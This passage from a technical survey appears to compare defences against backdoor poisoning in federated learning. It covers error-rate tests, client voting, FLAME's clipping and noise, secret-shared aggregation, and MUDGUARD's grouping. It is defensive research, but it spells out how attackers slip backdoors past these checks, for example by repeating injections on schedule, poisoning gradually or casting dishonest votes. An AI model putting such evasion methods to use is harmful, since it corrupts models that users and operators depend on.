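An operator adding a defence to an existing system must avoid breaking the rest of it. In their simulations, Apple's engineers kept the phone's learning rate constant because it is hard to adjust during training on real devices. A defence that needs new code on every phone would be a much bigger change than adjusting a learning rate. Ji and colleagues recommend that the phone's training software contain as little application-specific code as possible, so that other applications can reuse it. This favours defences that make no assumptions about what the model does.

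The account of Apple's system describes no defence against poisoning. The phone's software adds noise to each update for privacy before sending it. This noise might weaken an attack a little, but a malicious client could skip that step.

Testing a defence may take more work than designing it. *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), published by the UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, is an interview with four winners of the UK and US governments' prize challenges for privacy technology. In it, Mat Weldon of the Office for National Statistics said that every system was custom-built, with many parts that each need separate testing against attacks. Weldon found it easier to design a new system than to test one by attacking it, and expected standard protocols to emerge over the next few years, as they had for online commerce.

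Michael Fenton of the data company Trūata blamed small but critical design flaws on attempts to add privacy protection to old systems. Fenton said that starting again often gives a better result but can be prohibitively expensive. Fenton was talking about privacy breaches, which a poisoning defence added to an old system could also cause. For example, a filter that reads individual updates may require engineers to store updates that the system used to delete immediately.

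Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool pointed out that researchers have no common formal way to state what an attacker can do, which makes defences hard to compare. The attacker in one paper may be a client with mislabelled data, and in another a client that can send any update. RTAU advises operators to start from the most important risks of their own deployment and check that the threat model covers them.

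Google's new system runs the training program on servers, so an engineer could add a defence there without putting new training code on phones. But before a phone uploads anything, it checks that a public log contains the policy for its data, which includes the full text of the program that may process that data. The defence therefore has to be in the program before the data arrives, and attackers can read it. The operator can load settings such as thresholds later without publishing them, so attackers may not know those values.

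The same system limits what an operator can do after an attack. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because repeating earlier rounds would release a second noisy version of results already released, revealing more about people's data. An operator who discovered a backdoor planted in round 150 could not go back to round 149 in the same run. They would presumably have to start a new run and spend more of the privacy budget, the total amount that the released models may reveal about any one person. They might also need new data, because the keys to the old uploads expire (after 30 days in one of Google's examples).

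## Defences that test only the combined model

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but the server still sees the global model before and after adding the sum of the updates. A defence can therefore ignore the individual updates and examine the new model. Möllering tried this in 2019, and in 2020 Andreina and colleagues, including Möllering, refined the idea into BaFFLe. Both sets of results are now dated, and neither defence was tested against the distributed or layer-wise attacks used to test FedMAST. The approach is still attractive in practice because it works with secure aggregation without any new cryptography.

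### Looking for side effects in the error rates

The server can't test for a backdoor directly without the trigger, so Möllering's method checks for side effects. A client that trains the model to classify some cars as birds will probably also make it slightly more likely to misclassify other things as birds. This change may show up in the error rates of individual classes even when overall accuracy hides it.

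Each class has two error rates. The source error of "bird" is the share of bird pictures that the model gets wrong. The target error of "bird" is the share of all other pictures that the model labels "bird". A backdoor that makes the model label cars as birds should raise the source error of "car" and the target error of "bird".

Möllering condenses these rates into a single number per round, using one of two metrics. Metric 1 compares the classes with one another, and Metric 2 compares each class with itself one round earlier. If $e_r(y)$ is the error rate of class $y$ after round $r$, the versions with absolute differences are:

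$$M_1(r) = \sum_{\text{pairs } y,\,y'} \bigl|e_r(y) - e_r(y')\bigr| \qquad\qquad M_2(r) = \sum_{y} \bigl|e_r(y) - e_{r-1}(y)\bigr|$$

The thesis also tries squared differences, the square root of their sum, and a plain sum in which positive and negative differences can cancel.

Suppose there are only three classes, and a poisoned round raises the target error of "bird" from 4% to 9%:

| | Bird | Car | Ship | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
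|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4% | 3% | 5% | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | |
| After | 9% | 3% | 5% | 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |

To decide whether 12 is suspicious, the server takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the metric over the last ten accepted rounds. It accepts the new model if the new value is between $\mu - z\sigma$ and $\mu + z\sigma$, and otherwise goes back to the previous model. If the last ten values of Metric 1 alternate between 3 and 5, their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 1. With $z = 3$, the server accepts any value from 1 to 7 and rejects the 12.

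If the server misses one attack, this rule can let later ones through. Suppose that, in the same example, the server missed an identical injection ten rounds ago, so the window contains a 12 in place of one of the 3s. The mean is now 4.9 and the standard deviation about 2.5, which raises the upper limit to 12.5. The repeated attack passes, and its 12 replaces the old one in the window. An attacker who repeats the injection every ten rounds could therefore avoid detection indefinitely.

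The server also needs at least two earlier values to calculate a standard deviation, so the defence can start in round 3 at the earliest, and the rounds before that must be free of attacks. A longer window gives a steadier average but made detection worse in one example from the thesis. With a window of ten rounds, the defence caught 99% of injections with 4% false positives. It caught 87% with a window of 100 rounds and only 5% with one of 1,000, presumably because the longest window mixed the noisy early rounds with the calmer later ones.

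### Activation clustering

Möllering's second technique examines the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which are the 192 numbers the model uses to choose a label for each picture. When the backdoor makes the model label a car as a bird, the car's activations might still differ from those of a real bird.

The server runs its test pictures through the model and groups them by predicted class. It reduces the 192 numbers for each picture to between 3 and 15 numbers, then splits each class into two clusters. In a clean class, the split should be arbitrary, giving two clusters of similar size that lie close together. In a poisoned class, one cluster should be small, far from the other and full of disguised cars.

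This works only if the server's test pictures include some with the trigger. Möllering considered that reasonable for semantic backdoors, since their triggers occur naturally, and supplied the striped-wall pictures in the experiment. An earlier defence used much the same method against artificial triggers.

### The client feedback loop

In the third technique, clients test the global model. Each round, the server sends ten selected clients the current global model and the previous ten. Each client calculates the error-rate metrics on its own test data and checks whether the newest model falls within the accepted range. If it does, the client trains as usual and returns an update; otherwise, it returns an objection and doesn't train. If three or more clients object, the server goes back to the previous model.

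Testing the combined model and training on it in the same visit saves a round of messages. But the server then rejects a suspect model one round late, after some clients have trained on it, and has to discard their work.

Many clients together have more varied images than any server, but each client has far fewer. In the experiments, clients had about 100 test images on average and the server had 10,000, so one misclassified image changes a client's error rates about 100 times as much as the server's.

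### What the 2019 experiments found

Möllering tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, selecting ten in each of about 3,000 rounds. The data was unevenly distributed, and the network had about 800,000 parameters. The attacker used Bagdasaryan and colleagues' three car backdoors.

A malicious client took part in every tenth round, which is how often the server would pick any given client out of 100 on average. It multiplied its update by ten, which is enough for model replacement when each round has ten equally weighted clients. A larger multiplier overshoots. In trial runs, a multiplier of 20 cut main task accuracy by about 30%, which would be easy to notice.

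Möllering first applied the tests to recordings of 12 poisoned training runs, picked the most promising settings, and then used them in live training, where the server really did reject models. The live results, averaged over all runs of each setting, were:

| Who tests | Metric | Errors and range | Runs | Poisoned rounds caught | Clean rounds rejected | Main task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
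| Server | 1, absolute | Target, 3σ | 12 | 87% | 15% | 78% |
| Server | 1, squared | Target, 3σ | 6 | 77% | 9% | 78% |
| Server | 2, absolute | Target, 3σ | 12 | 65% | 6% | 78% |
| Server | 2, plain sum | Target, 3σ | 6 | 78% | 6% | 79% |
| Server | 2, absolute | Source, 2σ | 7 | 98% | 82% | 69% |
| Clients | 2, plain sum | Target, 2σ | 12 | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Clients | 2, plain sum | Target, 3σ | 3 | 6% | 1% | 78% |

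Möllering considered Metric 1 with absolute differences the best of the server tests. Its average false positive rate of 15% is misleading, though, because the standard deviation across runs was 27 percentage points. A few runs must have rejected far more clean rounds than the rest, and the thesis reports a rate of 8% for the successful runs. The test detected 87% of injections, so about 40 of the roughly 300 in a run would still get through.

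The source-error test wrongly flagged 14% of clean rounds on recorded runs, but rejected 82% in live training, probably because a live rejection affects what happens next. The rejected value doesn't enter the window, so the accepted range stays as narrow as before, and the model has to try again from the same place. A defence that does well on recordings of past training may therefore fail once it controls the training.

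The two client tests in the table differ only in the width of the accepted range. Narrowing it from three standard deviations to two raised detection from 6% to 80%, so an operator who set the range slightly too wide would have had almost no defence. The right width might well differ on other data, and finding it requires testing against known attacks.

Having both the server and the clients test the model didn't help much. Möllering divided the test data between them in three ways, and detection rates ranged from 75% to 84%, with false positive rates between 11% and 22%. These results may slightly understate the benefit of combining them, since each side had less data than it would have had alone.

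Activation clustering could not reliably tell poisoned classes from clean ones when Möllering compared five models before and after a striped-wall backdoor injection. On average the poisoned classes split more cleanly, as expected, but individual classes varied too much for any threshold to be usable. Settings that caught at least 80% of the poisoned classes also flagged at least 80% of the clean ones. Five models is a very small sample, but the test favoured the technique in other ways, since four of the five backdoors had an accuracy of 90% or more and the server had the trigger pictures. Möllering dropped the technique before any live test.

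### Möllering's verdict on the eight requirements

Möllering then checked the two surviving techniques against the thesis's eight requirements and ticked all of them, one in brackets. The experiments support some of these ticks better than others:

| Requirement | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| P-1, data stays local | Met | Clients send only updates and objections |
| P-2, secure aggregation | Met | Compatible on paper, but not implemented |
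| S-1, weak backdoor | Met | Backdoor accuracy stayed high in 5 of 18 runs |
| S-2, detectable backdoor | Met | The best tests missed 13% to 20% of poisoned rounds |
| S-3, low durability | Met | The backdoor persisted in the same 5 runs |
| F-1, main task accuracy | Met | About 78% with and without the defence |
| F-2, computing time | Met | 14 to 17 hours per run, against 16 without the defence |
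| F-3, communication | Met, in brackets | No extra messages, but each is 11 times as large |

The ticks for security are the hardest to justify. In the server test, Metric 1 was used in 18 runs, 12 with absolute differences and six with squared differences. A run counted as a success if backdoor accuracy was normally zero and otherwise stayed below the 15% to 20% that chance alone could produce. Thirteen runs met this standard, and in the other five the backdoor worked throughout training. Metric 2 did no better. With target errors and a range of three standard deviations, it stopped the backdoor completely in nine of 18 runs, at least halved its accuracy in five and failed in four.

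The defence failed in five of 18 runs (28%), and with so few runs the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 53%. Möllering justifies the ticks with the either-or standard described earlier, which the 13 successful runs meet. The failed runs meet neither that standard nor the stricter list, because enough injections went undetected for the backdoor to persist. It would be fairer to say that the defence usually met S-1 and S-3 and never fully met S-2.

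The tick for secure aggregation is more reasonable, even though the simulation averaged the updates without it. The defence needs only the combined model, and Möllering proposes treating clients who object as if they had dropped out, which the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues can handle. But the running times exclude the cryptography and, because the simulation ran on one machine, the time clients would need to download ten old models over a phone connection.

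Möllering acknowledges several other limits. All the results come from one dataset of small photographs and one attack schedule. Möllering also fixed the number of objections needed at three and tried no other values. The attacker did not try to evade the defence.

### How BaFFLe changed the test

BaFFLe keeps the feedback loop and replaces the rule that each client uses to judge a model. Möllering's metrics squeeze all the class error rates into one number, which can hide an unusual pattern if the total happens to look normal. Andreina and colleagues keep the classes separate. A client with the last $\ell$ or so accepted models proceeds as follows:

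1. For each pair of consecutive models, it calculates how much the source error and target error of every class changed. With ten classes this gives 20 numbers, which the client treats as a point in a 20-dimensional space.
2. It calculates the same 20 numbers for the step from the last accepted model to the new one.
3. It measures how isolated the new point is from the earlier ones, using a score called the local outlier factor.
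4. It objects if this score is higher than the average score of the most recent accepted steps.

The local outlier factor compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. Roughly:

$$\text{LOF}(x) \approx \frac{\text{typical distance from } x \text{ to its nearest neighbours}}{\text{typical distance from those neighbours to theirs}}$$

If ordinary training steps lie about 1 unit apart and the new one lies 5 units from the nearest of them, its factor is about 5. A factor near 1 means the new step is no more isolated than the others. Unlike a fixed distance, the factor adjusts to how much the error rates normally fluctuate.

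An average is a low threshold, since many harmless steps will score a little above it. When the server tested alone with windows of 10 or 20 models, it rejected between 11% and 19% of clean rounds on CIFAR-10. Voting filters out most of these mistakes. The server rejects a model only if at least $q$ of 10 clients object, where $q$ is called the quorum. With a quorum of five, the clients rejected at most 3% of clean rounds.

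The drawback is again network traffic. BaFFLe's models were about 10 MB each, so a window of 20 models adds about 200 MB for every selected client. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 MB.

### BaFFLe's results by window size

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, 100 clients trained a larger network than Möllering's, and the attacker used the striped-wall backdoor. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters divided among 3,550 clients, the attacker made the model mislabel one entire class, which should affect the error rates more than the striped-wall backdoor does. None of the clients who tested the model had images with the backdoor, so they could detect it only by its side effects.

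Most runs began with a finished model, at over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and continued for another 50 rounds. These are the results when only the clients voted, with a quorum of five. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between clients and server:

| Window | CIFAR-10: injections missed | CIFAR-10: clean rounds rejected | FEMNIST: injections missed | FEMNIST: clean rounds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
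| 10 models | 0–10% | 1–2% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 models | 0% | 2–3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 models | 20–60% | 0–2% | 0–10% | 0% |

With a window of ten models, BaFFLe accepted everything on FEMNIST, so it raised no false alarms but missed every injection. With the same window, it caught nearly all injections on CIFAR-10. Andreina and colleagues conclude that ten models were too few for FEMNIST but don't explain why. An operator who tuned the window on one dataset and moved to another could disable the defence without noticing, because it would raise no alarms, just as a working defence would if there were no attacks.

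The main result, a detection rate of 100% with false positives below 5%, comes from the window of 20. Andreina and colleagues chose that window because it did best in these same tests, so the result probably overstates its performance somewhat, although it also did well in their later experiments.

BaFFLe also did well when training was still at an early stage. The attacker injected two backdoors before the defence was switched on, at rounds 100 and 300, and on CIFAR-10 both disappeared within a round because the model was still changing so fast. BaFFLe then caught all but one of the later injections. (The paper gives their number as ten in one place and 12 in another.)

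### What zero misses can prove

How much a miss rate of 0% shows depends on the number of attempts. According to the description of the experiment, the attacker made three injections in each of five runs, at rounds 30, 35 and 40, which would be 15 injections for each setting.

The published results probably come from ten injections per setting, two per run, rather than 15. Several settings have an average miss rate of 10%, which 15 injections can't produce because each miss would add 6.7 percentage points. With ten injections, each miss adds 10 points, and the published standard deviations fit as well. The false positive rates on CIFAR-10 for the windows of ten and 20 also match 28 clean rounds per run, which leaves two poisoned rounds out of the 30 after the defence starts.

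If a defence misses each injection with probability $p$, independently of the others, it catches all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one at which such a score would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The upper limit on the miss rate is 18% for 15 injections without a miss and 26% for ten. A defence that misses one injection in four would still get a perfect score in about one of every 18 ten-injection tests. If the three ways of dividing the data count as separate tests, there were 30 injections without a miss, and the upper limit falls to about 10%. This is good evidence that BaFFLe catches most injections of this kind, but it can't show that the true detection rate is 99%, which is roughly what an operator would need to stop ten attempts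 in a row.

Andreina and colleagues went further than the thesis by testing an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker adjusts the poisoned update until it passes BaFFLe's test on the attacker's own data, but can't do the same with the other clients' pictures, having never seen them. When clients and server both voted, BaFFLe missed none of these injections. When only the server voted, it missed a third of them in two of the three data splits. The miss rates are multiples of one ninth, which suggests only nine injections per setting, but the comparison supports the idea that private and varied test data makes a defence harder to evade.

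An attacker who poisons the model gradually might have more success against BaFFLe. It compares each model with the models accepted just before it, so a series of small changes could shift what counts as normal. Once a backdoor is in place, it also stops changing the error rates, so a test that measures those changes can't detect it. The experiments didn't include a gradual attack.

### Dishonest votes

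As in Möllering's scheme, a low quorum lets malicious clients block clean models, and a high one helps them protect poisoned ones.

Suppose $n$ clients vote, $m$ of them dishonestly. Of the honest voters, a share $a$ notices a poisoned model and a share $b$ wrongly objects to a clean one. A quorum of $q$ works if it satisfies both conditions:

$$a\,(n-m) \;\ge\; q \qquad\text{and}\qquad m + b\,(n-m) \;<\; q$$

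The left condition ensures that honest clients can reject a poisoned model without help, and the right condition ensures that dishonest and mistaken clients together can't reject a clean one.

In the tests with the informed attacker, at least five of the ten clients noticed most injections, so Andreina and colleagues assume that half of the honest clients can judge a model correctly. From this they calculate that BaFFLe tolerates fewer than 3.33 dishonest voters out of ten. Because votes are whole numbers, the limit is actually two. Three dishonest voters could block clean models unless the quorum were at least four, and half of the seven honest voters is only 3.5, too few to reach that quorum. With two dishonest voters, half of the other eight is four, so a quorum of three or four works.

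The limit of 3.33 also assumes that honest clients never object to a clean model ($b = 0$). If one of the eight honest clients mistakenly objects, four is the only quorum that still works. If half of the honest clients were wrong about clean models too, no quorum would work, even without any dishonest voters.

Based on their experiments, Andreina and colleagues recommend a higher quorum, between five and seven. A quorum of five protects well against blocking. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten voters at random, five or more voters will be malicious in fewer than 0.1% of rounds. Three or more, enough to block an update in Möllering's version, will be malicious in 6% of rounds. But at least one voter will be malicious in about two-thirds of rounds, and if only half of the honest clients notice an injection, a single dishonest approval can be enough to let it through.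 Andreina and colleagues report no experiment in which malicious clients voted dishonestly.

*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023) adds an incentive scheme to a similar vote. Randomly chosen clients test the combined model on private data and decide by majority. Each voter reduces the model's performance to a single score and compares it with a threshold, which can come from the previous round. If that score is ordinary accuracy, a backdoor will barely change it, so even honest voters will not detect the backdoor.

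### From one combined model to several

In *FLShield*, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to voting on the global model. If every round contains a poisoned update, clients who vote correctly will reject every round, so the attacker can stop training without any dishonest votes.

This problem gets worse as the share of malicious clients grows. With ten clients per round, about 90% of rounds include no malicious clients if one client in 100 is malicious. That falls to 35% if one in ten is malicious, and to less than 1% if 40% are malicious, the default in Kabir and colleagues' tests. BaFFLe therefore suits a system that expects occasional attacks better than it suits a large phone network.

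FLShield asks clients to judge several mixtures of updates instead of one combined model. The server builds each mixture by averaging a group of similar updates or by blending one update with others that resemble it. For each class, clients report how each mixture changes the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The server ignores reports that differ too much from the rest, ranks the mixtures by how they do on their worst class, and keeps the updates behind the better half.

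When Kabir and colleagues tested this method against a distributed trigger on CIFAR-10, it reduced backdoor accuracy from 66% to below 2%, even with 40% of clients malicious. They also tested dishonest reports, which BaFFLe's designers had not done. In the worst case, these reports lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points, which was not enough to establish a working backdoor.

However, FLShield discards roughly the worse half of the mixtures even when nobody is attacking. The server must also see every update to mix them, unless it adds a separate cryptographic protocol, so FLShield gives up the main advantage of testing only the combined model. Kabir and colleagues compared FLShield with FLAME and three other defences but not with BaFFLe, so their results don't show how much the change helped.

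*Meta Federated Learning* (2021) stays closer to secure aggregation. The server divides the clients in a round into cohorts, runs secure aggregation within each, and looks for unusual cohort sums. If 50 clients form five cohorts of ten and one client is malicious, the server can discard ten updates instead of all 50, but it can't tell which of the ten clients was responsible.

*FedGT* narrows this down by letting the groups overlap, a method borrowed from medical testing, where laboratories pool blood samples to save tests. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. If only the first group tests positive, the second group's negative result clears client 2, so the malicious client must be 1 or 4. If both groups test positive, client 2 alone may be malicious, or one client from each group. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the server calculates how probable each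 explanation is and excludes the clients most likely to be malicious.

The groups can't be too large or too numerous. If every group contains a malicious client, every test is positive and the server flags every client. Smaller groups make this less likely but reveal more about each member. In the example, the server learns sums over three clients, so the clients have only as much privacy as secure aggregation among three would provide. The method is meant for consortia of up to about 50 institutions, and its main example has 15.

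FedGT also depends on its test detecting poisoned groups. The server evaluates each group's model on a small validation set and treats the best-performing cluster of groups as clean. The experiments used poisoned training data, including label flipping, which can make a model noticeably worse at recognising some class. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact would be much harder to detect with this test.

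### Asking voters for evidence

A yes-or-no vote is easy to fake because it comes with no evidence. Rieger and colleagues, who designed CrowdGuard, also object that BaFFLe's voters examine only the model's final outputs, which an attacker will try to keep inconspicuous.

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, address both points with a system called ARGUS, which has no central server. Each participant exchanges models with a few neighbours and examines each model it receives before using it, so ARGUS tests individual updates and offers no secure aggregation. The participant tries to reconstruct a trigger, a small pattern that makes the model give the same label to almost any picture. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found, and rejects the model only if enough of them reconstructed a similar pattern.

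Participants can identify false alarms by comparing the patterns they reconstruct. Two participants who reconstruct a real trigger find roughly the same patch of pixels, but if there is no trigger, they tend to find different, random-looking patterns that reflect their own data. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, participants acting alone rejected 82% of the models they received. Comparing patterns lowered this to 14%, about the same as a perfect filter would have rejected.

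Framing an honest participant also becomes harder, because a dishonest neighbour must produce a pattern that matches someone else's false alarm. A dishonest neighbour can still easily protect an accomplice by denying that it found anything, so ARGUS needs enough honest neighbours around every participant. In the main tests, two of the 16 participants were malicious, and each participant had three neighbours. The malicious participants lied in both ways, and the backdoor still worked less than 7% of the time.

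ARGUS missed 20% of poisoned models on CIFAR-10 and wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest ones. To compensate for the misses, it permanently excludes neighbours whose models it repeatedly rejects, which is possible only because participants can see who sent each model.

Biswas and colleagues leave semantic backdoors out of the scope of ARGUS. It looks for a small pattern that someone could add to any picture, and a semantic trigger, such as a striped wall behind a car, isn't such a pattern. The older error-rate tests of Möllering and BaFFLe don't depend on the shape of the trigger, so they still cover semantic backdoors.

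## Defences that check individual updates without revealing them

A server that could test each update separately could remove the poisoned ones and keep the rest. Designs that do this without letting the server's operator read the updates rely on several servers, protected hardware or proofs from the clients.

### How FLAME filters, clips and adds noise

Many later designs copy FLAME, from 2021, or compare themselves with it. An update is a long list of numbers, so it has a direction and a length, like an arrow. In each round FLAME does three things:

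1. It compares the directions of every pair of updates and looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the clients. It discards the updates outside that group.
2. It calculates the median length $S$ of all the updates and shortens any remaining update that is longer than this.
3. It averages what is left and adds random noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation of $\lambda S$. In the image tests $\lambda$ was 0.001.

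The second step replaces an update $u$ with:

$$u' = u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

If five updates have lengths of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 40, the median is 1.0, so FLAME shrinks the last one to a fortieth of its size. As long as most clients are honest, attackers can't push the median above the length of the longest honest update.

The majority rule in FLAME's first step is meant to counter decoys. If a defence discards the smaller of two groups, some malicious clients can send random updates to form that group, while the backdoored updates stay in the larger one with the honest updates. FLAME treats every update outside the majority group as an outlier, so it doesn't matter how many kinds of malicious update there are.

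This filter also rejects many honest updates. Nguyen and colleagues report the share of rejected updates that are poisoned, which they call the "true positive rate" but other papers call precision. On a word-prediction task with Reddit posts, the filter let no poisoned updates through, but only 22% of the updates it rejected were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, about 14% of the updates it accepted were poisoned. Backdoor accuracy was still 0%, because clipping and noise removed the effect of those updates.

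An attacker can also defeat the filter completely. In one test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its training data so that their updates filled the gap between honest and heavily poisoned ones. Backdoor accuracy was 100% with the filter alone and 0% with all three steps.

These are the main results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, FLAME | Main task accuracy, no defence | Main task accuracy, FLAME |
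|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for looking unusual | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Distributed trigger | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Mislabelled rare images | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Poisoned model kept close to the global one | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

FLAME stopped all four attacks, though in two cases main task accuracy fell by four or five points. It has done much worse in later tests by other researchers. In the comparison by Subramanian and colleagues described earlier, a distributed trigger and the layer-wise alignment attack each still worked about 90% of the time under FLAME. The set-ups differ, so neither result refutes the other, but an operator can't rely on the 3.2%.

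Not every reported failure of FLAME was real. One team said that its attack on federated graph networks got past FLAME, but it had implemented only FLAME's filter. Nguyen and colleagues say that they pointed this out and that the team then corrected its paper.

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that FLAME's noise removes backdoors, but it gives little assurance in practice. Part of the proof covers only linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks. The larger problem is that it relies on differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the training data can alter the probability of any outcome. The limit is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a small allowance. In the image tests $\varepsilon$ was 3,705, which makes the factor a number with more than 1,600 digits. A limit that high permits any backdoor, so the case for FLAME depends on its experiments.

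### Running FLAME on hidden updates

In the basic version of FLAME, the server reads every update. The private version uses two servers, and each client splits its update into two random-looking shares that add up to the original. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 100, as in the earlier masking example. Client A splits its 12 into 58 and 54, and client B splits its 30 into 91 and 39. The first server adds 58 and 91 to get 149, which wraps to 49, and the second adds 54 and 39 to get 93. These add up to 142, which wraps to 42, the sum of 12 and 30.

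The servers can add hidden values without communicating, but they have to exchange extra masked values for each multiplication. This is because the product of 12 and 30 includes terms such as 58 × 39, and neither server knows both numbers. Comparing the directions of two updates takes one multiplication per parameter. With 100 clients and a model of 20 million parameters, comparing all 4,950 pairs takes about 99 billion multiplications.

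Nguyen and colleagues measured about six hours of server time per round for a model and group of that size, even with a very fast connection between the servers. They argue that this is acceptable because phones are often offline. But Google's Japanese keyboard model needed 3,000 rounds, which took 38 days. At six hours per round, they would take more than two years, and Google had 65 times as many phones in each round.

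The private version also assumes that both servers follow the protocol. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Yordanov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, removed this assumption by running FLAME under a stricter protocol that is meant to stay secure even if a server deviates from it. A round with 50 clients and 100,000 parameters took 55 seconds and used 8.3 GB of traffic, 97% of which came from comparing the directions of updates.

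The time and traffic needed for these comparisons grow with the square of the number of clients. Going from 10 clients to 50 multiplied the traffic by 25. At the same rate, comparing updates from 6,500 phones would take about eight days and 135 TB per round, even for this tiny model. Ten hospitals training a model with 10 million parameters would need roughly 11 minutes and 38 GB per round, if time and traffic keep growing in proportion to the size of the model.

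Yordanov also tried revealing the lengths of the updates and the angles between them, so that the servers would not have to do the grouping in secret. With 50 clients, this saved only about 3% of the time, because the servers still had to calculate the angles in secret first. Revealing the angles and lengths would also have shown the servers which clients had similar data, and Yordanov concluded that the time saved did not justify this leak.

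### FLiPD's cheaper comparison

FLiPD, from 2026, reduces this overhead with a simpler comparison: it counts the bits in which two updates differ (their Hamming distance). The two servers add up each client's distances to all the others and reject the client if its total is more than two standard deviations from the mean.

FLiPD's main achievement is that clients send almost no extra data. A client generates a short random seed, sends it to one of two servers, and uses it to scramble the update it sends to the other. The first server can expand the seed into the scrambling pattern, so the client doesn't have to send the pattern. With 100,000 parameters, each client uploads 0.4 MB, the same as in ordinary federated learning. Chandran and colleagues report 51.6 MB for Elsa and 59.1 MB for Prio, two earlier systems.

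FLiPD's servers exchange 7 GB per round for 100 clients, and they can send nearly two-thirds of it before the updates arrive. Their total traffic per pair of clients is about a fifth of that in Yordanov's version of FLAME, although FLiPD assumes that the servers follow the protocol.

Hamming distance simplifies the comparison, but it can make similar updates look very different and different ones look similar. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so these neighbouring numbers differ in all four bits, while 0 and 8 differ in only one.

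A more fundamental flaw is that the two-standard-deviation rule can't reject all the malicious clients once they make up 20% of clients and all stand out in the same direction, however extreme their updates are. Suppose 80 honest clients each have a total distance of 500 and 20 malicious ones each have 1,000. The mean is 600 and the standard deviation is 200, so the upper limit is exactly 1,000 and every malicious client passes. If the malicious clients had totals of 10,500, the limit would rise to 10,500 and they would still pass. This is because at most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean.

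The paper's experiments used exactly that share of malicious clients. These are the main task accuracies on handwritten digits:

| Attack | Plain averaging | FLAME | FLiPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Krum attack | 89.2% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Label flipping | 77.2% | 83.6% | 68.8% |
| Trim attack | 75.4% | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Scaled-up updates | 90.7% | 88.1% | 89.6% |

The Krum and trim attacks are meant to ruin the model by exploiting two older aggregation rules. There were eight tests with an attack, including those on a second dataset, of people's movements. In six of them, FLiPD did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. Chandran and colleagues describe these as backdoor attacks but don't report backdoor accuracy, so there is no evidence yet that FLiPD stops a backdoor.

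FLiPD is more convincing at hiding individual updates from the servers. Each server also adds noise to the sum for differential privacy, but the strength of that protection is less certain. The amount of noise depends on how different two accepted updates can be, which Chandran and colleagues estimate from Hamming distances. That works for single bits, but flipping the highest bit of a 32-bit number changes the Hamming distance by only one but the value by about two billion.

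### MUDGUARD's separate models

FLAME and FLiPD both rely on the typical update being honest. If six of ten clients are malicious and send similar updates, FLAME keeps those six and discards the honest four. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sorts the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each group, and sends each model only to that group's members. It therefore doesn't have to decide which group is honest, and the six attackers poison only their own model.

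The system needs at least three servers, fewer than half of which may be malicious. A round works like this:

1. Each client adds noise to its update and keeps only the sign of each number, plus or minus. It splits the result into shares and sends one to each server.
2. The servers calculate how similar each pair of clients is, which gives every client a list of its similarities to all the others.
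3. They group clients whose lists are alike. Two honest clients with different data may not resemble each other much, but they may both differ from the attackers in much the same way.
4. The servers add up the updates in each group. The members use a special hash to check that the sum contains the right updates.

Comparing only the signs requires little computation and prevents an attacker from gaining by enlarging an update. It also removes information that would help tell clients apart. In a 2025 summary, also titled *MUDGUARD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues report that under some of the untargeted attacks, honest and malicious clients can end up in the same group early in training, but separate as their updates diverge.

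Backdoor accuracy was between 0% and 5%, even against an attack designed for this system. Main task accuracy was on average 0.8 percentage points below that of an honest group training without any defence. For a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a round took 48 seconds and 5.9 GB, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 GB for ordinary federated learning. That seems manageable for a group of hospitals.

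Grouping errors can expose private data. If the system puts one honest hospital in a group of attackers, the attackers can subtract their own updates from the sum and recover the hospital's update. Clients add noise in the first step to limit what this reveals.

Separate models also suit some operators much better than others. Each hospital can use the model its group produced, though a hospital with unusual patients might end up in a group of its own and gain nothing from the collaboration. A keyboard developer, however, needs one model to ship to everyone. If training produces three, the developer has to work out which is clean, and the largest group may be the attackers'.

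### CrowdGuard's inspection of hidden layers

CrowdGuard has clients examine one another's models inside trusted execution environments, because clients can test a model on real data, which most servers don't have.

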